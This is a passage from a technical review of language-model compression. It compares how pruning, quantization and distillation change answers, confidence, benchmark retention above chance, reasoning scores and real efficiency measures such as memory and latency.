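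Compression seems to add between 1 and 5 points. The range is rough because it combines experiments with different training settings, and some used the development set while Xu, Zhou and colleagues used the test set. They could have narrowed it by fine-tuning a second uncompressed BERT and adding it to their table.

The retraining explanation doesn't apply to every method. Rounding the weights after training involves no new fine-tuning, so the rounding itself changed 10.4% of the answers. By contrast, the pruned and 8-bit models that Xu, Zhou and colleagues distilled on MNLI differ from the original on 6.7% and 6.0% of the items, about as much as a fresh fine-tuning of BERT would.

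Compression has a clearer effect on answers in SST-2. The four compressed models give different answers from the original on 6.2% to 10.5% of the items, at least twice the 2.9% that differ after a new fine-tuning run.

On RTE, at the other end of the scale, two ordinary BERTs disagree on about 71 of the 277 development questions, so comparing a single pair of models can't show which answers compression changed. With that much disagreement, it would take nearly 16,000 questions to rule out a one-point loss, according to the earlier formula for paired tests.

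### Changes in confidence

A model can keep its answer but become much less sure of it. Probability loyalty measures this using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in distillation. If P and Q are the two models' probabilities for an item and M is their average, then

D_JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

probability loyalty = 1 − √D_JS.

If the original model gives the three labels for an MNLI pair probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the predicted label changes but probability loyalty is 0.99 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities instead go from 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the predicted label stays the same and probability loyalty is 0.69.

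The model rounded after training has one of the highest agreement scores in the table but the lowest probability loyalty, which is why both measures are useful. Low probability loyalty would be a problem for a system that passes a case to a person whenever the model's confidence falls below a set level. Distilled models have an advantage on probability loyalty because their training minimises a closely related quantity.

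*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters that chooses among named options. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of items, but its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Rescaling all the probabilities with a single fitted temperature reduced the error to 3.6%.

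Some probability measures predict how many answers change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 generative models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of next-word choices that changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. Khan and Tiwari found a similar ratio for rounding, 0.92, but the relationship broke down when they deleted layers, so total variation can't reliably replace a direct count of changed answers.

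### The 8-bit model that resisted attack

The attack in the table comes from TextFooler, a program that replaces words in a sentence and queries the model until the answer is wrong. Under attack, the original BERT got 8.1% of the MNLI items right. Rounding its weights to 8 bits raised this to 40.2% but lowered accuracy on normal sentences by 3.8 points. On SST-2, the same rounding raised accuracy under attack from 7.5% to 26.5%.

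The gain disappeared when Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained the rounded model further. It scored 7.1% under attack after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.5% after distillation. The order of the steps mattered, because a pruned model that they distilled and then rounded scored 38.4%. They suggest that rounding counteracts overfitting and that further training brings it back.

Alternatively, rounding may interfere with the attack. TextFooler chooses its replacements by measuring how they change the model's probabilities, and rounding may make those changes less informative. The program would then fail to find sentences that fool the model, even if many exist. To check this, researchers could test the rounded model on the altered sentences that fooled the original BERT. If it got most of them wrong too, the 40.2% would reflect TextFooler's limitations more than the model's robustness.

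Rounding is unlikely to have taught BERT anything about synonyms. A rise in accuracy under one attack is weak evidence that compression improved a model's understanding.

### Which items change

Results vary by chance between training runs, so researchers have to average over many runs to find the items that compression affects. In the most thorough attempt, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and compared each group's most common answer with that of 30 unpruned networks (*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*).

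On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the networks' most common answer for 5,136 images, about 10% of the test set. Removing 50% lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and changed the answer for 2,193 images. However, storing the weights in 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged, also changed the answer for 2,019 images. About 2,000 changes are therefore probably noise from images on which the networks were nearly evenly split. Pruning has a clear effect only when 70% of the weights are removed, which changed 3,073 answers, and at 90%.

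The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without knowing which were affected. They judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others required telling similar classes apart, such as two kinds of crab.

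This is evidence from vision, and nobody should assume that sentences behave the same way. But the results for BERT are similar in one respect. Zhong and colleagues trained 50 copies each of a very small BERT and BERT-large. BERT-large was 10 points more accurate on MNLI, yet the small model did better on at least 4% of the items. When one of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which items were which, the labels were correct for 66% of the items on which the small model did much better, compared with 86% of the rest. Bad labels explain some of the small model's wins but not all of them. (The small model was trained separately, so this is an effect of size rather than of compression.)

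Items also differ in how consistently models answer them. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs all got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI development items right and the same 526 wrong. Only the remaining 28% varied from run to run. In one of the 526, the first sentence gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the second attributes that figure to a report the first doesn't mention. MNLI's label is "follows", which is arguably a mistake, but a compressed model that began to give that answer would gain a point.

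### Answer flips in generative models

For large generative models, researchers usually call changed answers "flips". *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so its figures are lower than Xu, Zhou and colleagues' measure of disagreement would give. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise its figures by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and by 43% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

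"Accuracy Is Not All You Need" tested six quantization methods on models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by no more than about 2 points, but a larger share of answers flipped from correct to incorrect or the reverse. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of the answers on MMLU, depending on the model, and 3% to 6% on PIQA, which is easier.

The gains nearly cancel the losses, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so small disturbances change its wrong answers more often. The 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

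If such a model gets 60 of every 100 questions right, and half of the wrong answers that change become right, it loses 3.0 right answers and gains 2.6. Accuracy falls by 0.4 points, although 8.3 of every 100 answers have changed.

More recent results are just as balanced. *The Vulnerability Window* tested Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that picks the better of two responses.

In that 2026 paper, rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of the changed decisions, 94 went one way and 96 the other, and accuracy moved by 0.07 percentage points.

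Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that chooses from a fixed list of options, on 31,275 questions. A 4-bit version got six fewer right than the original. Compared with the original, 436 answers changed from right to wrong, 430 changed from wrong to right, and roughly another 135 changed from one wrong answer to another.

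Without quantization, restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size changed at most 0.92% of the decisions in a smaller set of 2,400, while 4-bit quantization changed 3.5% to 5.7% of Clef's. So most of the changes after quantization do come from compression, unlike the disagreement between fine-tuned BERTs.

Testing only on familiar kinds of data can underestimate how many answers compression changes. In Khan and Tiwari's tests of Laya, 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on the kinds of items Laya was trained for and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. But Laya is close to chance on those benchmarks, so many of the changed answers were little better than guesses before rounding.

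### When agreement is the wrong goal

Agreement matters most when a compressed model replaces one that people already rely on. A company may have checked the original for bias, set confidence thresholds for it or built other software around its answers. Each changed answer can undo some of that work, whether compression or retraining caused the change. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the company can do it on its own customers' text.

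Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on a particular task may be enough if getting that task right is all that matters. They describe flips as a warning that the model's behaviour has changed, whether or not the change leads to visibly worse results.

Agreement with the original model is a bad target where the original is wrong. BERT-base misses 15.5% of the MNLI test items, and a compressed model with 100% agreement would repeat every one of those mistakes. A model that answered every item correctly would agree with BERT-base only 84.5% of the time, less often than any of the nine compressed models does. Agreement would be especially low for a model that avoided the shortcuts on HANS, because BERT-base follows them on most of the pairs designed to make them fail.

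When the items are labeled, counting the right answers lost and gained separately shows how many were lost, which the disagreement rate alone doesn't. DistilBERT disagrees with BERT on 11.1% of items, but the items that BERT gets right and DistilBERT gets wrong could make up anywhere from 2.1% to 6.6% of the total. Someone deciding whether to replace BERT with DistilBERT would want to know the actual figure.

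## Compression studies of large generative models

After BERT, compression research turned to large generative models, which write text one word piece at a time. Researchers usually test these models without fine-tuning, by putting a task in the prompt and scoring the answer. Unlike a GLUE score, the result therefore can't include anything a compressed model relearned from labelled examples. But most of the standard tests offer a fixed set of answers, and the average score across them can hide serious damage, especially in pruned models.

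### Compression without retraining

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so the most common compression methods avoid it. They run the original model on a small sample of text, called calibration data, and use its internal signals to determine how to round the weights or which ones to remove.

Wanda and SparseGPT are pruning methods. Wanda scores each weight as |w| × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the typical size of the weight's input on the sample, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.2 with a typical input of 10 scores 2, so it ranks above a weight of 0.5 with a typical input of 1. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. Both methods can delete weights anywhere or follow a 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Some graphics chips can process that pattern faster. GPTQ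 and AWQ are popular methods for rounding weights to 4 bits.

### Perplexity and multiple-choice tests

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If it gives three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had guessed evenly among four words each time. Lower is better.

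Perplexity is quick to compute and needs no labels, but it averages over every word, and most words are weak evidence of what a model knows. If ten words in a 1,000-word text depend on factual knowledge, and compression cuts the model's probability for each of them from 0.5 to 0.05 while leaving the rest unchanged, perplexity rises by only 2.3%.

The other common tests are multiple-choice suites. The best known is MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions with four options each. A program usually counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write one.

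A program that guesses scores well above zero on MMLU, as it does on GLUE. MMLU's sampling error is much smaller, however, at about ±0.8 points compared with ±5.6 on RTE. Because the model is not fine-tuned for MMLU, there are no failed training runs, and it doesn't train on thousands of MMLU examples from which it could learn shortcuts. But MMLU doesn't test writing, which is what people mostly use generative models for, whereas GLUE tests BERT as a classifier, which is how people use it.

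### An early warning about perplexity

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested compressed versions of Vicuna, a family of chatbots, on LLM-KICK, its collection of existing tasks. Perplexity hardly changed up to 45–60% sparsity. But on trivia questions that Vicuna had to answer in its own words, every pruning method had lowered the original model's score by more than 5% by 30–35% sparsity, and even 8-bit rounding lowered it by 8–10%.

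MMLU scores fell more gradually, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to the easier task of selecting an answer. Their 5% tolerance is also looser on MMLU when scores are measured against guessing. Vicuna-7B scores 46.7%, so it could still pass after losing 2.3 points, a loss equal to 11% of its margin over guessing.

With relevant documents in the prompt, Vicuna-13B stayed within 5% of its original score on trivia questions up to about 50% sparsity. Pruning also did little harm to its summaries of news articles, though the harm was greater for long articles. Pruning seems to damage a model's recall of facts sooner than its ability to use text in the prompt.

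Pruning Vicuna-13B to the size of Vicuna-7B gave no better MMLU results than using the ordinary 7B model. The pruned model scored 46.3% with the best pruning method, against 46.7% for the 7B model, a difference within sampling error.

### Knowledge and reasoning scores

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their knowledge score is the average raw retention on MMLU and four other multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Their reasoning score covers the mathematics problems in GSM8K and MATH-500 and the hard four-option science questions in GPQA.

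The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's performance that each version keeps. The two Minitron models are distilled versions of about half the size, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers.

| Version | Knowledge | Multilingual and cultural | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 96.5 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 89.4 |
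| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 96.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 85.5 | 73.5 | 47.5 | 88.3 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 83.7 | 68.2 | 40.2 | 73.0 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7 | 59.4 | 29.9 | 51.8 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 51.7 | 30.7 | 43.5 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 92.3 | 66.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 95.1 | 65.3 | 61.4 | 44.7 |

With half its weights removed by Wanda, the model keeps 83.66% of its knowledge score and 40.15% of its reasoning score. The gap is larger for the Minitron model with fewer layers. It scores 60.9% on MMLU, close to the original's 61.4%, so testing it only on MMLU would miss the drop on GSM8K from 76.8% to 30.0%.

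Both 4-bit versions keep more than 99% of the knowledge score but only 81% to 87% of the reasoning score. Most of the clear loss is on MATH-500, where the original solved 151 of 500 problems, the AWQ version 110 and the GPTQ version 99. Both versions keep at least 93% of the original's score on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-7B loses less at 4 bits, keeping 95% of its reasoning score with AWQ and 99% with GPTQ.

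Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors may accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a ten-step solution 82% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes only 35%. A modest loss of accuracy could therefore have little effect on one-step questions but a large effect on mathematics problems, without any separate damage to reasoning. They also point out that developers usually check compression methods on tests like MMLU, and may have unintentionally optimised for them.

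Good scores on these tests don't guarantee safe behaviour either. Across 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. Llama's score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards) fell from 87.0 to 37.0 after GPTQ compression. That drop is uncertain because the grading program's results matched a human's on only 8 of 13 jailbreak examples.

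### Subtracting the guessing score

These results look considerably different when measured by above-chance retention. The table shows this for Llama-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda, using retention percentages calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Test | Guessing | Original | 50% removed | Raw | Above chance | 2:4 | Raw | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66% | 43% | 27.6 | 45% | 7% |
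| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 84% | 70% | 28.8 | 54% | 13% |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 88% | 82% | 50.0 | 64% | 47% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 86% | 80% | 47.9 | 60% | 42% |
| PIQA | 50 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 94% | 85% | 66.1 | 82% | 52% |
| GPQA | 25 | 33.3 | 23.3 | 70% | none | 24.6 | 74% | none |
| GSM8K | 0 | 76.8 | 19.5 | 25% | 25% | 4.4 | 6% | 6% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 25% | 25% | 3.8 | 13% | 13% |

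In the 2:4 version, MMLU accuracy falls from 61.38% to 27.57%. The model keeps 45% of its original accuracy but only about 7% of its margin above guessing, which falls from 36.38 points to 2.57. A program that guessed on the five knowledge tests would get a knowledge score of 43%, compared with 61% for this model. The program would also get a reasoning score of 25% without solving any mathematics problems, because GPQA is multiple choice.

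With half its weights removed, the model keeps an average of 72% of its above-chance score on knowledge tests and 17% on reasoning tests, counting GPQA as zero. This gap is wider than it appears from the raw scores. But the knowledge average depends heavily on the easier tests. On MMLU, which covers the most subjects, the model keeps less than half of its above-chance score, so "knowledge is preserved" describes the model poorly.

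Here the problem does show in perplexity, which Wanda raises from 5.61 to 8.61. Perplexity is less helpful for choosing between the 4-bit versions. GPTQ has the lower perplexity, 5.75 against 6.14 for AWQ, but AWQ scores slightly higher on all three reasoning tests.

### Recognising an answer and writing it

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much seeing the right answer among the options helps a pruned model on multiple-choice questions. They tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in two formats, before and after half of its weights were pruned with Wanda. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages, and each prompt included a passage to answer from. In open generation, the model wrote a short answer. In multiple choice, a program picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

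Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats, 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali became "recognition-only" after pruning, meaning that the model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. Because the original model had answered all of these questions correctly, the percentages include losses but no gains, and chance changes alone could produce some of the losses.

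Averaging over all the questions avoids that problem. Wen and colleagues divided each drop in accuracy by the most the model could have lost in that format. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above guessing, or 0.05. The normalised drop was 0.21 in open generation and 0.10 when the prompt listed the options but the model still had to write the answer. Making the wrong options more similar hardly changed the results.

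The pruned model still ranked many of the missing answers near the top. In the main test, the model always wrote the most probable next word piece. For the recognition-only questions, the first piece of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 after pruning. For half of the questions, Wen and colleagues also had each model write ten randomly varied answers per question.

| Questions with a right answer | Original | Pruned |
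|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| At least one of ten varied answers | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers the rank of correct answers instead of removing them. This does little for a user who sees only one answer, unless something can pick the right one out of ten candidates.

The prompt included the passage, so the model could find the answer by reading. Recovering the answer therefore doesn't prove that the pruned weights still store the fact. The results are compatible with LLM-KICK, where pruned models did much better with documents than without them.

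Some of the loss may be only a change in wording. To a question about when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one answered "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but agrees with the first. The scoring program marked it wrong because it looks for the text of the reference answer. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 points, perhaps partly because the example showed what kind of answer was wanted.

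In Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, however, pruning hurt multiple-choice performance at least as much as open generation, so a multiple-choice test would have revealed the damage. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Phi-3-mini is also small but had a recognition-only rate of 49.6%, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B.

### Which abilities survive

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 35 versions of six models on ten benchmarks. They used three 4-bit quantization methods and pruned with SparseGPT. The table shows results for the Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

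| Test | 8B original | GPTQ, 4-bit | 50% removed | 2:4 | 70B original | GPTQ, 4-bit | 50% removed | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: all instructions in a prompt | 74.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 39.4 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K: mathematics | 84.5 | 80.1 | 54.4 | 11.7 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 90.2 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval: programming, one attempt | 69.5 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 12.8 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 76.2 | 52.4 |
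| HumanEval: 100 attempts | 83.5 | 80.5 | 60.4 | 17.7 | 89.6 | 89.0 | 86.6 | 66.5 |
| C-Eval: Chinese exams | 53.2 | 50.3 | 38.3 | 30.2 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| RoleEval: facts about people and characters | 43.6 | 37.5 | 33.7 | 27.0 | 58.1 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 37.8 |
| EQ-Bench: judging emotions | 66.0 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 76.9 | 67.2 |

The 70B model loses less performance than the 8B model under every kind of compression in the table. With half its weights removed, it solves 86.6% of programming problems when given 100 attempts at each, only 3 points below the original. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the compressed model can often still produce a right answer after its first attempt fails, and programmers can run tests to find a program that works. But the 8B model with 2:4 pruning solves only 17.7% of the problems in 100 attempts, so repeated attempts don't recover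 most of its programming ability.

Like von Rad and colleagues, Ning and colleagues describe knowledge as relatively stable under compression. But their scores suggest the opposite for ordinary 50% pruning once guessing is subtracted. The 8B model keeps 64% of its GSM8K score but 47% of its above-chance score on C-Eval, a four-option multiple-choice test. The 70B model keeps 95% and 78%, respectively. The other four models also keep a larger share of their GSM8K scores.

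Calibration data may explain part of the disagreement over whether knowledge or reasoning survives pruning better. Von Rad and colleagues normally used web text, while Ning and colleagues used instructions with answers. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B pruned with SparseGPT rose from 36.9% to 55.0%, and its MMLU score from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of the problems came from GSM8K's own training set, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. The language of the tests may also matter, because C-Eval is in Chinese and pruning hurt Llama's multilingual scores more than its English ones.

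Ning and colleagues also find that compression damages rarer knowledge more than broad exam knowledge. The gap widens when the score expected from guessing is subtracted. With 2:4 pruning, Qwen2.5-14B keeps 61% of its raw score on C-Eval and 49% on the Chinese half of RoleEval, but only 44% and 14% of its above-chance score.

They argue that compressed models can still follow individual instructions after losing the ability to coordinate several. With 2:4 pruning, the 8B model follows 52.5% of individual instructions, down from 82.4%, while its score for whole prompts falls further, from 74.7% to 39.4%. But these results don't require a separate loss of coordination, because following each instruction less often would produce a similar pattern. If a prompt has two independent instructions, a model that follows each one 82.4% of the time follows both 68% of the time, while a model that follows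 each one 52.5% of the time follows both only 28% of the time.

Pruning harms some kinds of social reasoning more than others. On ToMBench, which tests reasoning about other people's thoughts and feelings, models with 2:4 pruning keep 94% of their original score on white lies but about 61% on irony and on beliefs about other people's beliefs. The 4-bit versions keep at least 96% on all three. These percentages are raw ratios, and the one for pretend play rises to 162% after 2:4 pruning, more likely because the original scores were low than because social understanding improved.

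The scoring rule can change which compression method looks better. On GSM8K, a strict rule accepts only a number that follows a set marker, while a flexible rule searches the output more broadly. Under the flexible rule, Qwen2.5-7B keeps 95% of its score after GPTQ quantization and 93% after pruning removes half its weights. Under the strict rule, it keeps 50% after quantization and reaches 130% after pruning. The strict scores alone would make pruning look like an improvement and quantization look very harmful.

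### Nearly lossless compression

Some compressed models show almost no loss on the usual tests. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models kept at least 99.3% of their average score when compressed to between 4.98 and 6.55 bits per weight. All their benchmark scores were within sampling error of the original models' scores.

The same paper calls standard benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for comparing such models, because models with meaningfully different output probabilities can get similar scores. For example, one 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B keeps 99.9% of the original's benchmark score but gets 0.954 on a measure of how well its output probabilities match the original's, below the 0.99 the paper requires for lossless compression. Equal scores can also hide answer flips, where compression changes some answers from right to wrong and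 others from wrong to right.

Evidence from generated text is more convincing than multiple-choice scores. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026) tested a translation model after storing its vocabulary table, which is only one part of the model, in 8 bits instead of 16. The table shrank from 2.01 to about 1.0 GB, and the translation-quality score, about 65, changed by at most 0.18 points. Further training of a 4-bit version improved translations of text similar to the training data but worsened translations of other text, so the developers rejected it.

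Quantizing a whole model to 8 bits usually causes little loss of accuracy on standard tests. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that several 8-bit methods kept accuracy within 2.5% of the original in most cases. Results at 4 bits varied more with the method, the task and the size of the model.

### How quantization and pruning differ

With the best-known methods and common settings, quantization does less damage than pruning and saves more memory. Von Rad and colleagues measured the file size and speed of Llama-3.1-8B. The table combines those results with the model's scores on two tests.

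| Version | File size | Word pieces per second | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.96 GB | 41,498 | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 5.40 GB | 41,562 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 14.96 GB | 42,337 | 40.6 | 19.5 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 14.96 GB | 71,194 | 27.6 | 4.4 |

Removing half the weights made the model only 2% faster and didn't shrink the file, presumably because the file still stored the zeros. The 2:4 pattern made the model 72% faster but reduced MMLU accuracy almost to the level of guessing. GPTQ cut the file size by nearly two thirds with little effect on throughput. GPTQ probably scored better because rounding changes most weights slightly, while pruning sets half of them to zero.

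Calibration data also affects pruning and quantization differently. Calibrating with mathematics and science problems helped von Rad and colleagues' pruned models but made no consistent difference to the reasoning scores of their models quantized with AWQ. It also lowered the quantized Qwen-2.5-7B's HellaSwag score from 79.6% to 54.7%.

Small models lose the largest share of their scores from pruning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B keeps 12% of its score after Wanda removes half the weights, while Qwen3-14B keeps 88%. After GPTQ quantization, they keep 83% and 97%. The 32B model doesn't fit the trend. It scores 71.7% before pruning, 72.6% after Wanda and 0.8% after SparseGPT, a gap so large that a technical failure seems more likely than a loss of mathematical ability.

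Quantized models still need harder tests than MMLU. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding usually changed general test scores little but lowered reasoning scores more. Most of Qwen3-30B's losses on reasoning tasks were under 4 points, but Qwen3-4B lost much more on a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper also warns that low-bit models can write longer answers, and accuracy scores don't reflect the extra computation. Wen and colleagues compared formats only on pruned models, so it is unclear how often quantized models can pick out answers that they can no longer write.

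The advantage of quantization also depends on how the weights are rounded. *LogbQuant* (2026) tested a simple 4-bit method with evenly spaced values, and the models scored close to random guessing on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and PIQA. With the same method at 8 bits, they nearly matched the originals. Light pruning can do less harm than such crude 4-bit rounding. With several of the pruning methods that Jaiswal and colleagues tested, Vicuna stayed within 5% of its original trivia score at 20–25% sparsity.

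## How to report a compression trade-off

Whether pruning or quantization does less harm depends on the method, the amount of compression, the test and the hardware. Many compression papers have reported little more than a single score at a single size, which leaves out most of the trade-off.

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues tried to find out which pruning methods work best by combining the results of 81 papers, and concluded that it was impossible. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common combination of dataset and network appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any other pruning method. Most tested each network at three or fewer levels of compression, often just one.

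The papers also used the same terms differently. Some used "compression ratio" to mean the original size divided by the compressed size, and others used it to mean the share of the network removed, so a network cut to a quarter of its size could have a ratio of 4 or 0.75. Published counts of the operations that AlexNet, a well-known image network, needs to process one picture ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

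Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks. In one experiment, they trained two copies of the same network with different settings and applied two pruning methods to each. One of the methods never beat the other when both started from the same copy. But it seemed better when it started from one copy and the other method started from the second, even when they compared only the change in accuracy. Dividing a compressed model's score by the original's, as GLUE retention does, probably doesn't solve this problem either.

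Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but GLUE papers have similar faults. The MiniLM paper, for example, compares its model with an unusually low set of DistilBERT scores.

### Measures of cost

Compression can reduce storage, memory use and latency, and increase throughput. Storage is the size of the file on disk, and memory is the space a model takes up while running. The two can differ because a program may unpack a small file into a full-size copy. *CompressionBench* (2026) warns that this can cancel the memory saving. Latency is the time a user waits for an answer, and throughput is the number of examples processed per second. If a computer processes a batch of 100 examples in one second, its throughput is 100 examples per second, but each user waits one second.

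Energy is harder to measure. In *Efficiency Pentathlon*, Peng, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran translation models on a single computer and measured the power drawn through its cable. The graphics chip used at most about a third of that power, so software that reads only the chip's consumption would miss most of it.

Compression also takes time and computing resources. Training DistilBERT took 90 hours on eight graphics chips, or 720 chip-hours, whereas rounding the weights of a finished model needs no training. Von Rad and colleagues therefore record the time and peak memory each method needs to produce the compressed model.

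Researchers often report only parameters or operations, assuming that all these measures decrease together. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives several counterexamples. One image model comes in versions that cut a picture into patches of different sizes. The version with the largest patches has more parameters than the version with the smallest (95.3 million versus 86.5 million), but it takes 0.11 milliseconds per picture instead of 7.17.

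A parameter count is misleading when a network uses the same weights several times. An operation count ignores how many operations can run at once and how long the chip waits for data from memory. DistilBERT needs half as many operations as BERT-base, but it took only 39% less time in Sanh and colleagues' test. *The Framework Tax (2023)* warns that operation counts often fail to predict real efficiency. Measured speed avoids these problems, but it applies only to the hardware and software tested.

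Even efficiency measurements can conflict. In Peng and colleagues' tests, a translation model with 314 million parameters translated better than one with 74 million and matched it on latency, memory and energy, but had lower throughput. Someone might choose the larger model to translate one sentence at a time but the smaller one to translate a whole library.

Combining the measures into one score hides how a method does on each, much as GLUE's average hides differences between tasks. Von Rad and colleagues' runtime score is the geometric mean of throughput and latency, each relative to the best method. A method with the best throughput but four times the lowest latency gets √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, or 50 out of 100, the same as a method that is half as good as the best on both measures.

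### Why removing weights may not save time

Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once. A zero inside a block takes as long to multiply as any other number. To skip the zeros, a program must track where the nonzero weights are, and looking them up takes time.

A file that stores only the nonzero weights also has to record their positions, which takes space. Suppose half of a model's 16-bit weights are zero. If the file stores a 16-bit position with each remaining weight, it is as large as before. If it uses one bit per original weight to mark which ones remain, it needs an average of 9 bits per original weight, 8 for the values and 1 for the mark, which saves 44%.

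In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) timed training on Google's TPU v4 chips and found that models with half their weights removed ran no faster than full ones. They note that some Nvidia chips can speed up the regular 2:4 pattern but not scattered zeros, which is consistent with von Rad and colleagues' timings of Llama.

Newer software may change this. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes programs that read the weights from memory in compressed form, then rebuild the full blocks on the chip. They still multiply the zeros but move less data, which helps because reading weights from memory is often the slowest part of generating text. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a considerable speed-up over other implementations with moderately sparse weights.

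Sparse models can also run faster on ordinary processors. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) measured a speed-up of about four times for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 90% of its weights removed, using software written for sparse networks. But the speed-up is useful only if the model still works, and Gordon and colleagues' BERT could no longer judge grammar with that many weights removed.

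### Pareto frontiers

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both quality and resource use and better on one of them. Choosing a model that isn't on the frontier means giving up quality or using more resources for no benefit.

The scores below come from ELUE, a benchmark for efficient language models that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Efficient NLP*. It averages scores on six tasks, including MRPC and STS-B. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters but needs about as many operations as an ordinary model of the same depth.

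| Model | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 | 13.4 | 88.2 |
| BERT-base with attention heads removed | 86 | 9.2 | 83.0 |
| DistilBERT | 67 | 6.7 | 86.9 |
| TinyBERT, 6 layers | 67 | 6.7 | 87.6 |
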